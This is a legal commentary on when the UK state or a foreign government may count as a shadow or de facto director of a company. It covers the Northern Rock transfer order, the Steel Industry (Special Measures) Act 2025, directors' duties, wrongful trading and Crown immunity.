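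## Special statutes for nationalised and rescued companies

A minister who regularly tells a whole board how to vote will probably become its shadow director, unless legislation confers the power to give those instructions. Governments that expected to steer a particular company closely have sometimes wanted firmer protection. When Britain nationalised the mortgage bank Northern Rock in 2008, the Treasury provided that the state would not count as a shadow director. For British Steel in 2025, Parliament instead gave a minister power to give the company orders and made it a crime to disobey them.

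### Northern Rock and article 17

The Treasury made *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008*, which took effect on 22 February 2008, under emergency banking legislation. The order transferred all the bank's shares to the Treasury Solicitor, a government legal officer who held them for the Treasury. As long as the Treasury wholly owned the bank, it could appoint or dismiss directors of any company in the group by written notice, whatever that company's articles said.

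The general exemptions for ministers and statutory functions did not yet exist, so a Treasury that kept instructing Northern Rock's board would soon have become a shadow director of the bank. Article 17 prevented this by providing that, while the Treasury owned the whole bank, nobody on a list of protected persons could be a shadow director of Northern Rock or its group companies for the purposes set out in a Schedule. The protection applied whether the person had sent the board a suggestion or an order, and the person did not need a statutory power to send it.

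The list named ministers of the Crown, the Treasury, the Treasury Solicitor and the Bank of England, which had been lending to Northern Rock since the previous autumn. It also covered anyone who worked for them or acted on their behalf. This protected special advisers, as well as civil servants who emailed the board without asking the minister. It would also have protected a company that managed the shares for the Treasury, as UKGI does for other shareholdings. The protection may have reached further, because the list included people acting for "any of the persons" on it. A consultant acting for the Treasury was one of those persons, so the wording, read literally, also covered the consultant's subcontractor.

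The Schedule is long because the drafters had to list provisions of the Companies Act 1985 as well as the 2006 Act, which the government was still bringing into force. The entries most valuable to the state covered the general duties, derivative claims and wrongful trading. Others removed the rules on directors' conflicts, loans and property deals with the company, and the duty to appear in the register of directors. The Schedule also lists section 249 of the Insolvency Act, which defines who is "connected" with a company. This matters when the state has lent the company money, because a liquidator can look further back for payments that unfairly preferred a connected creditor.

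The Schedule lists no provisions of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, so in theory a court could still have treated a Treasury minister as a shadow director when deciding whether to ban him or her from running companies. An application for such a ban was unlikely. The general exemptions of 2015 also cover disqualification, so on this point they are wider than article 17.

### The price of the exclusion

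Article 17 applied only while the Treasury owned the whole bank, so selling a single share to an investor would have ended the protection. The condition has some logic, since a sole shareholder has no minority to oppress, but it makes this kind of exclusion useless for a partial rescue such as that of the Royal Bank of Scotland, where private shareholders kept a stake throughout.

It is less clear whether instructions given before a sale would have stayed protected after it. Article 11 protects the bank's directors for anything they did during public ownership, even if they have since left the board. Article 17 provides only that the protected persons are not shadow directors "while" that ownership lasts. A liquidator who sued after a sale could argue that the sale had ended the protection. A court would probably reject this and ask who owned the bank when the Treasury gave the instruction,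 because otherwise the protection would disappear just when somebody outside government could sue.

Article 17 also does not cover claims that someone was a de facto director rather than a shadow director. A Treasury official who had started attending and voting at Northern Rock's board meetings without an appointment would therefore have had no protection under it. Article 11 would have protected the rest of the board from liability for what they did as directors, but not the official. It covered only people appointed during public ownership, existing directors whom the Treasury had approved in writing, and their alternates.

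Article 11 gave the bank's properly appointed directors strong protection. Company law normally makes void any provision that exempts a director from liability for breach of duty, but the article disapplied that rule. It also barred proceedings against them, including derivative claims, unless the Treasury waived the protection in writing. A nominee who voted as the Treasury instructed without thinking about it would still have breached section 173, but nobody could have sued without the Treasury's permission. A nominee on the board of a shipbuilder in which the government owns 40 per cent has no comparable protection.

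### Ireland's wider exclusion

Section 49 of Ireland's Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010, an emergency law for the country's failing banks, excluded de facto as well as shadow directorship, which closed the gap that the Treasury had left. An official who took on a director's role in the boardroom would therefore have had a defence to both claims. The Act was temporary, and its powers appear to have lapsed at the end of 2014.

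The UK's general exemptions are permanent and apply to any company, whether or not the state owns shares in it. But they depend on what a minister wrote and under what power, while article 17 depended only on who the person was. Neither the general exemptions nor article 17 covers de facto directorship. A British court would give an Irish statute little weight when interpreting section 250, although a liquidator could fairly point out that a statute can exclude de facto directors in a few words.

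### The Steel Act, section by section

Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* on Saturday 12 April 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament had not been recalled to sit on a Saturday since the Falklands war. The Act let the Secretary of State tell British Steel's directors what to do, but the directors stayed in office and Jingye remained the owner. A legal commentary on LexBlog notes that the Act did not automatically give the government direct control of the company.

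Under section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, the Secretary of State can direct a steelmaker only after giving it a notice that specifies particular assets in England. The company must have stopped using the assets or be at risk of doing so, and the Secretary of State must consider it in the public interest for their use to resume or continue. The government's notes to the Act present these two conditions as alternatives, but the Act joins them with "and".

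Once the company has the notice, the Secretary of State can direct how it uses the assets. The directions must be in writing and can only be given to keep the assets in safe use. The Act's examples of what they can require include signing contracts, making payments, appointing officers and exercising a management function "in a particular way". The notes add cancelling or changing contracts for sale, supply or carriage. A minister could therefore require the company to buy coking coal, choose who signs the purchase order and make the company pay the supplier.

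The Secretary of State can also direct the company not to start insolvency proceedings. Putting a company into administration is one of the main ways directors can limit their liability for wrongful trading once they know it cannot avoid insolvent liquidation. The direction removes that option, and section 6 is meant to make up for this.

Directions bind the company and its "relevant persons", which the Act defines to include its directors and any shadow director. Parliament wrote the definition of a shadow director in 1917 to expose foreign control of British companies, and a minister could now use it to direct the people who controlled a Chinese-owned one. Jingye could not have relied on the exemption for parent companies, which applies only to certain chapters of the Companies Act.

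Section 3 allows the Secretary of State to act in the company's place if he or she considers there is a risk that the company will disobey a direction or that someone will frustrate its purpose, even if no breach has occurred. The Secretary of State may then do anything that the company or a relevant person could do to keep the assets in safe use. That includes entering the premises by force, signing contracts, appointing officers, paying wages and exercising "any function of management". These acts count as the company's own unless the Secretary of State specifies otherwise in writing. The Crown can recover its expenses from the company or from other companies in its group.

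Sections 4 and 5 deal with enforcement. A company or relevant person who disobeys a direction without reasonable excuse commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. A group company commits an offence if it deliberately obstructs compliance. The Secretary of State can also ask the High Court for an injunction.

Under section 6, nothing a person does or refrains from doing in compliance with a direction can give rise to, or count towards, a "cause of action" against them. If a director keeps British Steel out of administration because a minister has directed it, a liquidator should not be able to rely on that delay in a wrongful trading claim. Disqualification proceedings are less clearly a "cause of action", so a careful director would want the board minutes to mention the direction.

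Section 6 does not protect the Secretary of State from a director's liability, because giving a direction is not an act done in compliance with one. The official notes describe the protection more broadly, as covering things done as a result of the Secretary of State's own steps, but the Act limits it to those who comply with a direction or with a demand for help under section 3.

The Secretary of State may, but need not, compensate anyone who suffers loss because somebody complied with a direction. Section 7 also allows regulations for a wider compensation scheme, but payments under that scheme go to the steelmaker, not to the shareholder whose investment has lost value.

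### Are directions under section 2 exempt?

A written direction under section 2 is about as clear an example as there is of a direction given in exercise of a statutory function. As long as the directions stay within the section, the board may obey any number of them without making the Secretary of State its shadow director, even for the purposes of wrongful trading.

The difficulty will come from what ministers and officials say in addition to the formal directions. Suppose the Secretary of State directs British Steel to keep both furnaces running, and over the next few months an official telephones the finance director about pension contributions, which customers to chase first and whether to sell a warehouse. The official puts none of this in writing, and some of it has little to do with the furnaces. At best, the ministerial exemption covers the calls that only give advice.

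Appointments carry a similar risk. The Secretary of State can direct the company to appoint four new directors, and that direction is exempt. But the power to direct an appointment does not include a general power to instruct the person appointed. If the four form a majority and take informal orders from the department, the state can still become a shadow director.

The exemption also depends on the purpose of the direction. An order to sell rails cheaply to the state railway would be hard to justify as keeping a furnace in safe use. The minister could reply that the exemption covers even a mistaken use of the power, but it would be safer to explain in each direction how it helps keep the specified assets running.

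### Does stepping in make the state a de facto director?

Redwood's *In the absence of a clear plan to improve an industry* (2025) objected that the minister could now act in the name of a company "of which he is not a director". Redwood meant this as a political complaint, but whether the minister is a de facto director is also an open legal question. A person who signs a company's contracts, appoints its officers and runs its works does much of what directors do, and the statutory-function exemption does not extend to de facto directors.

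The Secretary of State's most obvious defence, that acts under section 3 are the company's acts "for all purposes", is weaker than it looks. When an ordinary director signs a contract for a company, that is also the company's act, but the director still owes the company duties for the decision to sign. The rule makes the company liable to a supplier for the price of an order, but does not clearly settle what the person who placed the order owes the company.

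The purpose of the power provides a better argument. Section 3 allows the Secretary of State to act only to keep specified assets in safe use, and the reason for doing so is the public interest. A director must promote the success of the company. If running a furnace at a loss is good for the country and bad for British Steel, the Secretary of State cannot serve both, and Parliament can hardly have conferred a power whose use would breach its holder's duty. The majority's reasoning in *Holland* supports the same conclusion, because the Secretary of State would be acting in a separate capacity with its own legal basis. Someone who overrides the board by statute is also not really part of the company's governing structure, which is what Lord Collins looked for.

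The liquidator would argue from the drafting that Parliament left the ordinary law in place. Ministers had Northern Rock and the Irish Act as precedents, and this Act protects everyone who obeys the Secretary of State without mentioning the Secretary of State's own position. That inference is possible but seems weak for an Act that went through both Houses in a day, and a court would probably find that section 3 alone does not create a de facto director. If officials stayed on after the emergency, or started making decisions about parts of the business unrelated to the specified assets, they would then be in much the same position as Mr Jones in *Aston*.

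### British Steel since April 2025

Alliance News' *UK business secretary in British Steel instructions amid emergency law* (2025) reported that the minister was giving the company instructions, which sounds like section 2. ChinaTechNews' *U.K. owes compensation for British Steel losses* (2026) describes the government as having taken "operational control", which could mean section 3 or intensive use of section 2. The difference affects the recovery of expenses as well as de facto directorship, because the Act lets the Crown recover expenses from Jingye's group only if it incurred them under section 3. In June 2026 an opposition MP, whose speech appears in Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, put the cost to taxpayers at over £1.3 million a day.

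The written directions would settle the point, but the Act does not require ministers to publish them or lay them before Parliament. The Constitution Society similarly criticised the Act's powers as "disguised legislation" whose use escapes parliamentary scrutiny.

By May 2026 talks with Jingye had failed. Kyle (2026), in *Letter from the Secretary of State*, told a Commons committee that a new Bill would allow the government to nationalise steel companies and would repeal the 2025 Act. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and British Steel passed into public ownership the next day. In Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the minister Blair McDougall apologised because the regulations had come into force before the government could lay them before Parliament. An adviser should check whether the repeal has taken effect before relying on section 2 of the 2025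 Act for any steelmaker.

The government chose to make the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026*, although the new Act also allows it to transfer shares. The title suggests that the state took over the business and left the old company behind. If so, the state may have acquired any claims against itself arising from the fifteen months in which ministers could direct British Steel, because the Act covers transfers of rights as well as property. If it did not, the old company may still hold those claims, and its shareholder has good reason to investigate them.

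Ministers also made regulations to modify the general law for the transfer, and both Houses had approved them by 14 October, according to UK Parliament's timeline for the *Modification of the Law (British Steel Limited Property Transfer) Regulations 2026*. Any equivalent of article 17 would probably be in these regulations. If there isn't one, ministers who want to instruct British Steel's new board can rely only on the general exemptions. The board is still being formed. Its chair, the turnaround specialist Alan Lovell, started on 14 September, according to *Alan Lovell takes over as British Steel chair as government pursues turnaround* (Salvador, 2026).

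Jingye has demanded compensation and begun negotiations under investment treaties, reserving the right to go to arbitration. It repeated the demand on 25 August (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*). McDougall had told the Commons that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and that the compensation "could be nil". Jingye has also talked of holding British Steel's management legally liable, without explaining how. Section 6 of the 2025 Act would be the managers' first defence for anything they did because a minister directed it.

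### A standing power to direct

Emergency legislation is a clumsy way to direct a company that the state means to keep. Parliament has given the government power to direct some of these companies from the start. Section 4 of the UK Infrastructure Bank Act 2023 allows the Treasury to direct the bank, now called the National Wealth Fund, on how to deliver its objectives, which are to help tackle climate change and to support regional and local economic growth. The Treasury does not have to wait for a crisis or prove that any asset is at risk.

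A power like this gives the state much of what article 17 gave it at Northern Rock, but more openly. If the Treasury directs the bank to invest more in ports, the statutory-function exemption applies. The power has limits, because an order to lend to a developer the minister favours would be hard to describe as a direction about the bank's objectives.

The shareholder's power to direct the Post Office's board under Article 7F is similar to the Treasury's power to direct the National Wealth Fund, but it comes from the company's own constitution rather than from legislation, so the statutory-function exemption probably does not cover it. If the Secretary of State used it regularly, he or she, unlike the Treasury, would have to argue, as Mr Naggar did successfully in *Smithton*, that these were the acts of a shareholder and not of a director. That argument is respectable, and a single use of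 the power would not create a habit of obedience anyway.

A standing power to issue formal directions can still count against a minister who ignores it. If an official rang the chief executive instead of the Treasury issuing a direction, a liquidator will ask why. It will be hard to believe that the call was only advice if the board always did as it was told and the Treasury never used its formal power.

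## What the state would owe and whether it can be sued

A state found to be a shadow director has to pay only if it broke a duty to the company and caused a loss, or if an insolvency statute requires it to contribute. Even then, a court must have the power to give judgment against it. Judges have worked out much of the law on duties and losses in cases about banks, consultants and a department store, but they have not settled how much of it binds the Crown.

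### What a shadow director owes

Section 170(5) of the Companies Act sets out how far the seven general duties apply to shadow directors. Until 26 May 2015 it applied them only so far as "the corresponding common law rules or equitable principles so apply", which left the question to judges, who disagreed.

Lewison thought in *Ultraframe* that a typical shadow director would not usually owe the company fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee owes, because he has only "indirect influence" and does not deal directly with the company's assets. He thought this was even clearer where the shadow director had pursued his own interests throughout. On that view, a department that steered a shipbuilder for reasons of regional policy would owe the company little.

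Both parts of this reasoning have critics. Moore objects that many non-executive directors never handle a company's assets either, yet owe the duties in full. Morgan, in *Instant Access*, thought that acting in one's own interests was a poor reason to find no duty, because it might equally show that the person owed a duty and broke it.

Mr Justice Newey took a wider view in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013). Murray Richards was a consultant to Centenary Holdings. Burges Salmon's *Do shadow directors owe duties too* describes the allegation that he and an appointed director had caused the company to make nine payments totalling over £10 million. Walker Morris (2014) reports that the court found the payments were not in the interests of the company or its creditors and that Richards had acted dishonestly. Newey held that a person who takes on the role of instructing a board can also take on responsibility,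 whatever he privately intended. A shadow director will therefore typically owe fiduciary duties "in relation at least to the directions or instructions that he gives". These normally include a duty to act in good faith in the company's interests.

That duty is awkward for ministers, who usually instruct a board for public reasons. A minister who believes that closing a yard would be better for the company, but orders it to stay open to save jobs in the town, would break the duty Newey described.

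Section 89 of the 2015 Act then replaced section 170(5). The general duties now apply to a shadow director "where and to the extent that they are capable of so applying". Moore thinks this only codified the position the courts had already reached. Witney thinks it goes further, because the duties Newey recognised depended on the circumstances and concerned the instructions given, while the new wording contains neither limit. Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords that the government wanted to preserve the courts' flexibility, and confirmed this by letter in February 2015. According to the Act's explanatory notes, judges can still decide case by case and draw on the earlier authorities.

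Witney's main worry is section 175, the duty to avoid conflicts of interest. An appointed director with a conflict can ask the other directors to authorise it or rely on a clause in the articles. A shadow director may be unable to do either, and often won't realise that he needs to. The problem would be worse for a government, because the department that owns 40 per cent of the shipbuilder may also regulate shipyards, buy ships and subsidise a rival. If section 175 applied to it in full, the department would break the duty by doing its ordinary work. A court would have good reason to hold that the duty is not "capable" of applying so widely.

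Morgan noted that under section 1157 a court can excuse an appointed director who acted honestly and reasonably, but cannot excuse a shadow director, who is not an officer of the company. A shadow director could therefore be liable for a technical breach when an appointed director would escape. Morgan thought, without having to decide the point, that judges could avoid this by treating a shadow director's duties on conflicts as duties to act honestly and reasonably.

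The Secretary of State could also settle some of these questions through regulations under section 89 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*. If both Houses approve, the regulations can adapt the general duties for shadow directors or disapply some of them. A minister who proposed such regulations while instructing a company's board would need to justify doing so.

Moore lists the transactions that need shareholders' approval when one party is a director, and a shadow director counts as a director for these. If the Ministry of Defence were the shipbuilder's shadow director and bought a dock from it for £20 million, the company's shareholders would normally have to approve the sale, provided the Companies Act binds the Crown.

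### The duty follows the instruction

The best guidance on which decisions a shadow director can be liable for comes from a dispute over a chain of bowling alleys.

The Standish family and others owned Bowlplex, which ran 16 bowling sites. In 2010 the company breached a term of its bank loan, and the Royal Bank of Scotland moved its account to a restructuring unit. The following year a subsidiary of the bank, West Register, took more than a third of the shares and the right to send an observer to board meetings. It sent its employee, Mr Sondhi. After a second restructuring in 2012, West Register held 60 per cent of the shares and the original shareholders held 20 per cent. They sued for about £17.7 million.

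*Standish & Ors v The Royal Bank of Scotland Plc & Anor* (Marsh, 2018) sets out the claimants' allegations that Sondhi went beyond his role as an observer. He allegedly added items to the board's agendas, decided that the company would hire a turnaround consultant and insisted on one from the bank's shortlist of three. He was then said to have made the company appoint that consultant as chairman and told him to dismiss the managing director. For the purposes of the hearing, the bank accepted that these facts could make Sondhi a shadow director.

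The claim still failed because the shareholders complained about the second restructuring, and none of the instructions they relied on concerned it. Chief Master Marsh struck out the claim, and Mr Justice Trower dismissed the appeal. Trower (2019) explained that the instructions create the relationship between a shadow director and the company, so they also limit what the shadow director owes. Someone who instructs the board on everything may owe duties across the whole business, but someone who instructs it on one subject owes duties on that subject.

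If the department regularly tells the shipbuilder's board where to buy steel, it may be liable for a ruinous steel contract, but it should not be liable for the £50 million that the board loses on a ferry order the department never mentioned. Trower accepted that there is "room for some debate" about how close the connection must be. An instruction to appoint a particular chief executive might lead to losses on all sorts of contracts. The claimant would have to explain how the instruction caused each loss, which the Bowlplex shareholders did not do. They relied partly on an instruction to dismiss the managing director, which came after the restructuring it was supposed to have caused.

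Trower found another inconsistency in the shareholders' case. They said the company had "no choice but to agree" to the bank's terms. He held that a board that gives in to commercial pressure has not been directed to agree, so they could not also argue that the bank had directed the board. The reasoning matches *Buzzle* and would help a department that attaches conditions to its loans.

The case also shows that private shareholders find it hard to sue, because they generally cannot claim for a fall in the value of their shares that merely reflects the company's loss. The Bowlplex shareholders tried to avoid this rule by alleging a conspiracy. The private owners of the other 60 per cent of the shipbuilder would face the same difficulty unless they brought a derivative claim on the company's behalf.

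A shadow director's duties are less clear when it says nothing. An appointed director can be liable for failing to act. Morgan asked whether a shadow director could be too, or whether it could avoid a breach simply by giving no instruction, but he left both questions open. Trower's reasoning suggests that a shadow director would not be liable for staying silent. If the shipbuilder's board asks the department for a decision on its pension deficit and gets no reply, the department has given no instruction on which to base a duty. It would have given one if it had told the board to do nothing about the deficit.

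All these cases concern events before May 2015, when section 170(5) was reworded. Trower applied the old wording, although he thought the new wording would have made no difference. It is therefore settled that a shadow director can owe fiduciary duties. It is likely, but not certain, that these duties still extend only to matters connected with its instructions.

### Claims when the company fails

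The duties change as a company approaches insolvency. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), a solvent company had paid its parent a €135 million dividend while facing an uncertain bill for cleaning up a polluted river. It became insolvent nearly ten years later. The Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or bordering on insolvency, or once an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. A real risk of insolvency at some later date is not enough, so the claim over the dividend failed. The worse the company's position, the more weight creditors' interests carry, and they come first once insolvent liquidation is inevitable.

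If a shadow director owes the duty of good faith when it gives instructions, it should also have to consider creditors' interests. A minister who tells a nearly insolvent shipbuilder to spend its last £10 million finishing a royal yacht could be in breach even if every shareholder agreed. Creditors cannot sue for this breach themselves, but a liquidator can sue in the company's name.

Section 214 of the Insolvency Act 1986, on wrongful trading, expressly applies to shadow directors. A liquidator must prove that the company went into insolvent liquidation, that at some earlier time the defendant knew or ought to have concluded that there was no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration, and that the defendant was a director or shadow director at that time. The court then orders whatever contribution to the company's assets it thinks proper, unless the defendant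 took every step it should have taken to minimise the loss to creditors. A similar section applies to companies in administration.

The test of knowledge covers both what a reasonably diligent person in that role would have known and what the defendant actually knew. A department that receives the shipbuilder's cash forecast every week will find it hard to argue that it did not foresee the failure.

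**Misfeasance** is a general name for breaches of duty and misuse of the company's property. Section 212 contains the summary procedure that the tax authority used against Mr Holland. It does not cover shadow directors as such, but it covers anyone who "has taken part" in managing the company, so a liquidator might try to use it against an official who did. Otherwise the liquidator can bring an ordinary claim in the company's name.

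**Fraudulent trading** under section 213 covers anyone who is knowingly a party to a business being carried on to defraud creditors, even if they are not a director of any kind. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this can include outsiders, as Maitland Chambers' *Supreme Court judgment in Bilta (UK) Ltd v Tradition Financial Services Ltd* describes. A liquidator would have to prove dishonesty, so the claim is unlikely against a minister who sincerely hoped for a rescue.

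If a company has failed and a court finds a director or shadow director unfit, the court disqualifies them for between two and fifteen years. The Secretary of State normally decides whether to apply for a ban, so a minister would have to seek an order against a colleague or predecessor. But a court that finds someone liable for wrongful trading can impose a ban without an application. Banning a department from running companies would achieve little, but a ban would matter more to a minister or official who hoped for a career in business afterwards.

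### How the BHS judgments fixed the sums

The department store chain BHS collapsed in 2016, a year after its owner sold it for £1. Its liquidators sued the former directors, and Mr Justice Leech gave judgment in June 2024 in *Wright and Rowley, BHS and others -v- Chappell and others*. According to Peters & Peters, the judgment contains the largest wrongful trading award an English court had made.

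The later award for breach of duty was much larger than the wrongful trading awards, which Mondaq (2024) puts at about £6 million or £21 million, depending on the director. Leech found that directors had kept the company trading without properly considering its creditors, which he called trading misfeasance. He left the amount for a second judgment, in August 2024, as Melegari (2024) explains in *BHS directors ordered to pay over £100m in respect of trading misfeasance*. He then ordered two of the directors, Dominic Chappell and Lennart Henningson, to pay £110.23 million. JD Supra notes that their liability is joint and several, so the liquidators can pursue either man for all of it.

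Part of the gap arises because the directors' breach of their duty to consider creditors began before they should have known that BHS could not be saved, so there was a longer period of losses to count. Section 214 also lets a judge order whatever contribution seems proper, which may be less than the full loss, whereas compensation for breach of duty is meant to cover what the breach cost the company. Where the breach caused the company to go on trading, the starting point is the increase in its net deficiency, the amount by which its debts exceed its assets.

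These figures may not be final. Mondaq's *BHS directors liable for trading misfeasance* described the August judgment as possibly the first authority on compensation for breaching the *Sequana* duty, and warned that there might be an appeal. Chappell had not appeared, and according to the extract on vLex, Leech thought Chappell could seek permission to appeal and might also be able to ask for a rehearing. An adviser should check the court record before relying on the £110.23 million.

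The Court of Appeal has since insisted on a close link between breach and loss. In *Next Generation Holdings Limited & Anor v Alec Finch & Anor* (Snowden, 2026), the directors of an insurance broker, a father and son, had taken £3.51 million of clients' money to pay the firm's bills. The trial judge made them pay for the firm's trading losses as well, because the firm would have closed much earlier without the stolen money. He drew an analogy with wrongful trading (Solicitors Journal, *Court of Appeal narrows damages in Next Generation Holdings v Finch*).

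Lord Justice Snowden held that this was wrong. The directors had breached their duties by taking the money, and nobody had alleged that they ran the insurance business badly. The loss they caused was the firm's liability to repay its clients. After some adjustments, the award fell by £598,994.

The two cases are reconcilable because the breach in BHS was the decision to go on trading. But a liquidator who sues a government will have to be precise about which instruction the claim relies on. An instruction to keep the shipbuilder open can support a claim for the losses that followed, but an instruction to hide a bill from the auditors may not, even if the company would have closed sooner had the auditors seen it.

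### A minister who says "keep trading"

The shipbuilder's board has followed the department's instructions for a year. On 1 March, when the company's net deficiency is £400 million, the finance director reports that insolvent liquidation is now unavoidable. The minister tells the board to keep trading until after a trade summit, and it does. When the company goes into liquidation in November, its net deficiency is £520 million.

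A liquidator would start with the increase:

£520 million − £400 million = £120 million.

The two figures must be comparable. The £400 million might assume that the yard would finish its half-built frigates and sell them at full price. If closing the yard on 1 March would have left the frigates worth £30 million less, the true deficiency that day was £430 million, and the increase falls to £90 million.

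The court would then subtract losses unrelated to the decision to continue. In *Re Brian D Pierson*, an earlier wrongful trading case, the judge tried to exclude the effects of bad weather. If a storm did £15 million of damage to the dock in July, and would have done so even if the yard had closed, £75 million remains. The judge could order the state to contribute some or all of that, and could also order the appointed directors to pay. A minister's instruction to carry on is not a defence for the directors, but it might well persuade a judge that the department should pay the larger share.

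The department's best answer would be evidence that it had committed money. If the Treasury had formally agreed on 1 March to lend the shipbuilder £500 million, a reasonable director might have thought that liquidation was avoidable, and the date used for the calculation would move. A minister's assurance that "something will be sorted out" is much weaker evidence, particularly if the board had asked for a written commitment and not received one.

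The ministerial exemption would not cover this instruction, though a valid statutory direction would be exempt.

The liquidator might prefer to allege a breach of the duty to consider creditors, because that duty can arise earlier. Suppose the company was already on the edge of insolvency the previous November, with a deficiency of £340 million, when the minister first told the board to ignore its suppliers' claims and carry on. The starting figure would then be £180 million, before any deductions. The company could not recover the same losses twice.

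The state may also be a creditor. If it had lent the shipbuilder £200 million without security, it would normally share in whatever the liquidator collected, including its own contribution. But after a finding of wrongful trading, section 215 allows the court to rank that debt after all the company's other debts. The state could then pay the contribution and get nothing back on its loan.

### Does the legislation bind the Crown?

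That example assumes that a court can apply the Companies Act and the Insolvency Act to the Crown. A statute binds the Crown only if it says so or if this is a necessary implication. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), where a prisoner wanted the statutory smoking ban enforced in state prisons. The court held that the ban did not bind the Crown. For a statute to bind the Crown by necessary implication, its words, read in context and in light of its purpose, have to show that Parliament must have meant it to. It is not enough that the statute is for the public good, or that it would do more good if it bound the Crown, but a claimant does not have to prove that it would be wholly useless otherwise.

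The Companies Act has no general provision that binds the Crown. The Insolvency Act has a limited one. Section 434 declares, "for the avoidance of doubt", that provisions derived from the Insolvency Act 1985 bind the Crown on a short list of matters:

- remedies against companies or individuals, or against their property;
- the priority of debts;
- transactions at an undervalue and preferences;
- voluntary arrangements;
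- discharge from bankruptcy.

Wrongful trading comes from the 1985 Act, but the list does not mention it. A liquidator would argue that an order to contribute is a "remedy", which the list does mention. The Crown would reply that this item restricts what it can do as a creditor, for example by seizing an insolvent company's goods, and does not create remedies against the Crown. The Crown's reading fits the rest of the list better, but Parliament introduced the list with the words "for the avoidance of doubt", which leaves room to argue that it is incomplete.

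Preferences are on the list, and shadow directorship exposes the Crown most clearly there. A preference is a payment that puts one creditor in a better position than it would have had in the liquidation, and that the company made partly because it wanted to improve that creditor's position. A liquidator can normally challenge only preferences made in the six months before the insolvency began. If the creditor is connected with the company, as a shadow director is, the period is two years and the court presumes that the company wanted to prefer it. Suppose the shipbuilder repaid £60 million to the department 18 months before it failed. The liquidator could not recover the money as a preference if the department was an ordinary lender, but would have a good chance of doing so if the department was a shadow director and the company was already insolvent when it made the repayment.

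The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 does not remove the difficulty with wrongful trading. It allows people to sue the Crown in contract and tort without its permission, much as they would sue a private person, but section 40 preserves the presumption that statutes do not bind the Crown. A liquidator also cannot rely on the Crown's liability for its employees' torts to hold it liable for a nominee's mistakes as a director, at least if a court follows *Kuwait Asia Bank*.

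### What the 2015 exemptions imply

A liquidator's best argument that the Crown is bound comes from the exemptions. If the Crown and its ministers could never be liable for wrongful trading, Parliament had little reason to add the ministerial exemption to the Insolvency Act, which the government's first draft had not amended. The Treasury also would not have needed to exclude wrongful trading when it nationalised Northern Rock.

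The exemption covers only what a minister does as a minister, so the Crown cannot easily explain it as protection for ministers who act privately. The Crown could argue that Parliament wanted to protect ministers from being sued personally, but the presumption that statutes do not bind the Crown normally protects its servants too. In *Cooper v Hawkins* (1904), for example, the driver of an army steam engine could not be convicted of breaking a statutory speed limit, because the limit did not bind the Crown, whose business he was on.

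The Crown has two better answers. First, lawyers often draft protection against risks that may not exist. Parliament may have wanted to spare ministers an argument about the presumption, or to remove consequences that clearly do bind the Crown, such as the longer period for preferences. Second, an assumption about the law does not change it. Under *Black*, the question is whether Parliament must have meant to bind the Crown when it enacted the liability, and a later exemption is indirect evidence of that. When Parliament wanted the 2015 Act to cover governments, it could do so explicitly, as in the Act's new register of people who control companies, which treats governments and corporations sole as individuals.

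The exemptions are good evidence that their drafters thought ministers were exposed. They are probably not enough on their own to satisfy *Black*, though a judge already troubled by the facts could rely on them, together with section 434, to find that it was satisfied. The leading cases leave the question open, so a minister has a respectable defence, but it might fail.

### Ways around the presumption

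A liquidator can avoid the presumption by relying on a rule that does not come from a statute. In *Vivendi*, Newey based the duties on equity, the body of law judges developed for trusts and similar relationships. If section 170 does not bind the Crown, the older equitable duties arguably still do.

That argument also has weaknesses. The 1947 Act deals with claims in contract and tort, and breach of fiduciary duty is neither, so the liquidator would have to show that people could bring such claims against the Crown before 1947. Judges are also reluctant to turn political responsibilities into fiduciary duties. In *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977), the people of Ocean Island in the Pacific argued that the Crown had been their trustee when it arranged the mining of their phosphate. Sir Robert Megarry thought that they had been badly treated, but held that the Crown's obligations were governmental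 and that a court could not enforce them as a trust. The Crown would argue that a minister's efforts to save a shipyard are governmental too. The liquidator would answer that telling a company's board how to spend the company's money is much closer to ordinary directorship than governing an island is.

The liquidator could also sue a state-owned company that gave the instructions. In *Tamlin v Hannaford* (1950), the Court of Appeal held that the body running the nationalised railways was not a Crown servant and was bound by the Rent Acts. If UKGI or the British Business Bank instructed a board on its own account, it would probably have to defend a wrongful trading claim on the merits. If UKGI was only passing on a minister's orders, it would argue that it was acting for the Crown and shared the Crown's protection.

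A claimant could also sue a minister or official personally. Courts can hold Crown servants personally liable for wrongs they commit in office, such as assault or dishonest assistance. If the liability exists only under statute, they can cite *Cooper v Hawkins* to argue that they share the Crown's protection. The government's Cabinet Manual says that the Crown indemnifies ministers for what they do in the course of their duties, so the taxpayer would normally pay. A liquidator might still sue an individual, because naming a minister in the claim would put strong pressure on the department to settle.

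If a claimant wins against the Crown, the court certifies the sum due and the department must pay it. Bailiffs cannot seize government property to enforce the judgment.

### Foreign governments

A foreign government that instructs the board of a UK company starts with fewer defences than the UK government. Its ministers are not Ministers of the Crown, so the ministerial exemption does not cover them, and the statutory-function exemption refers to UK legislation. The presumption in *Black* protects the UK Crown. A foreign state must instead rely on the State Immunity Act 1978, which makes it immune from the UK courts unless one of the Act's exceptions applies.

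The exception most likely to apply is in section 3, for commercial transactions. These include loans and any other commercial, industrial or financial activity in which a state engages "otherwise than in the exercise of sovereign authority". A private investor can also instruct a company's directors, and a political motive does not make the act sovereign. The House of Lords took that approach under the common law in *I Congreso del Partido* (1981). After the 1973 coup in Chile, Cuba had for political reasons ordered a ship taking sugar there to turn back. Cuba could not claim immunity because it had acted as the owner of a trading ship.

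On that reasoning, a foreign ministry that owned 40 per cent of the shipbuilder and told its board to keep trading would probably not be immune. It would have a stronger claim to immunity if the state had used a power that only governments have, such as passing a law that forbade its own citizens on the board to vote for closure.

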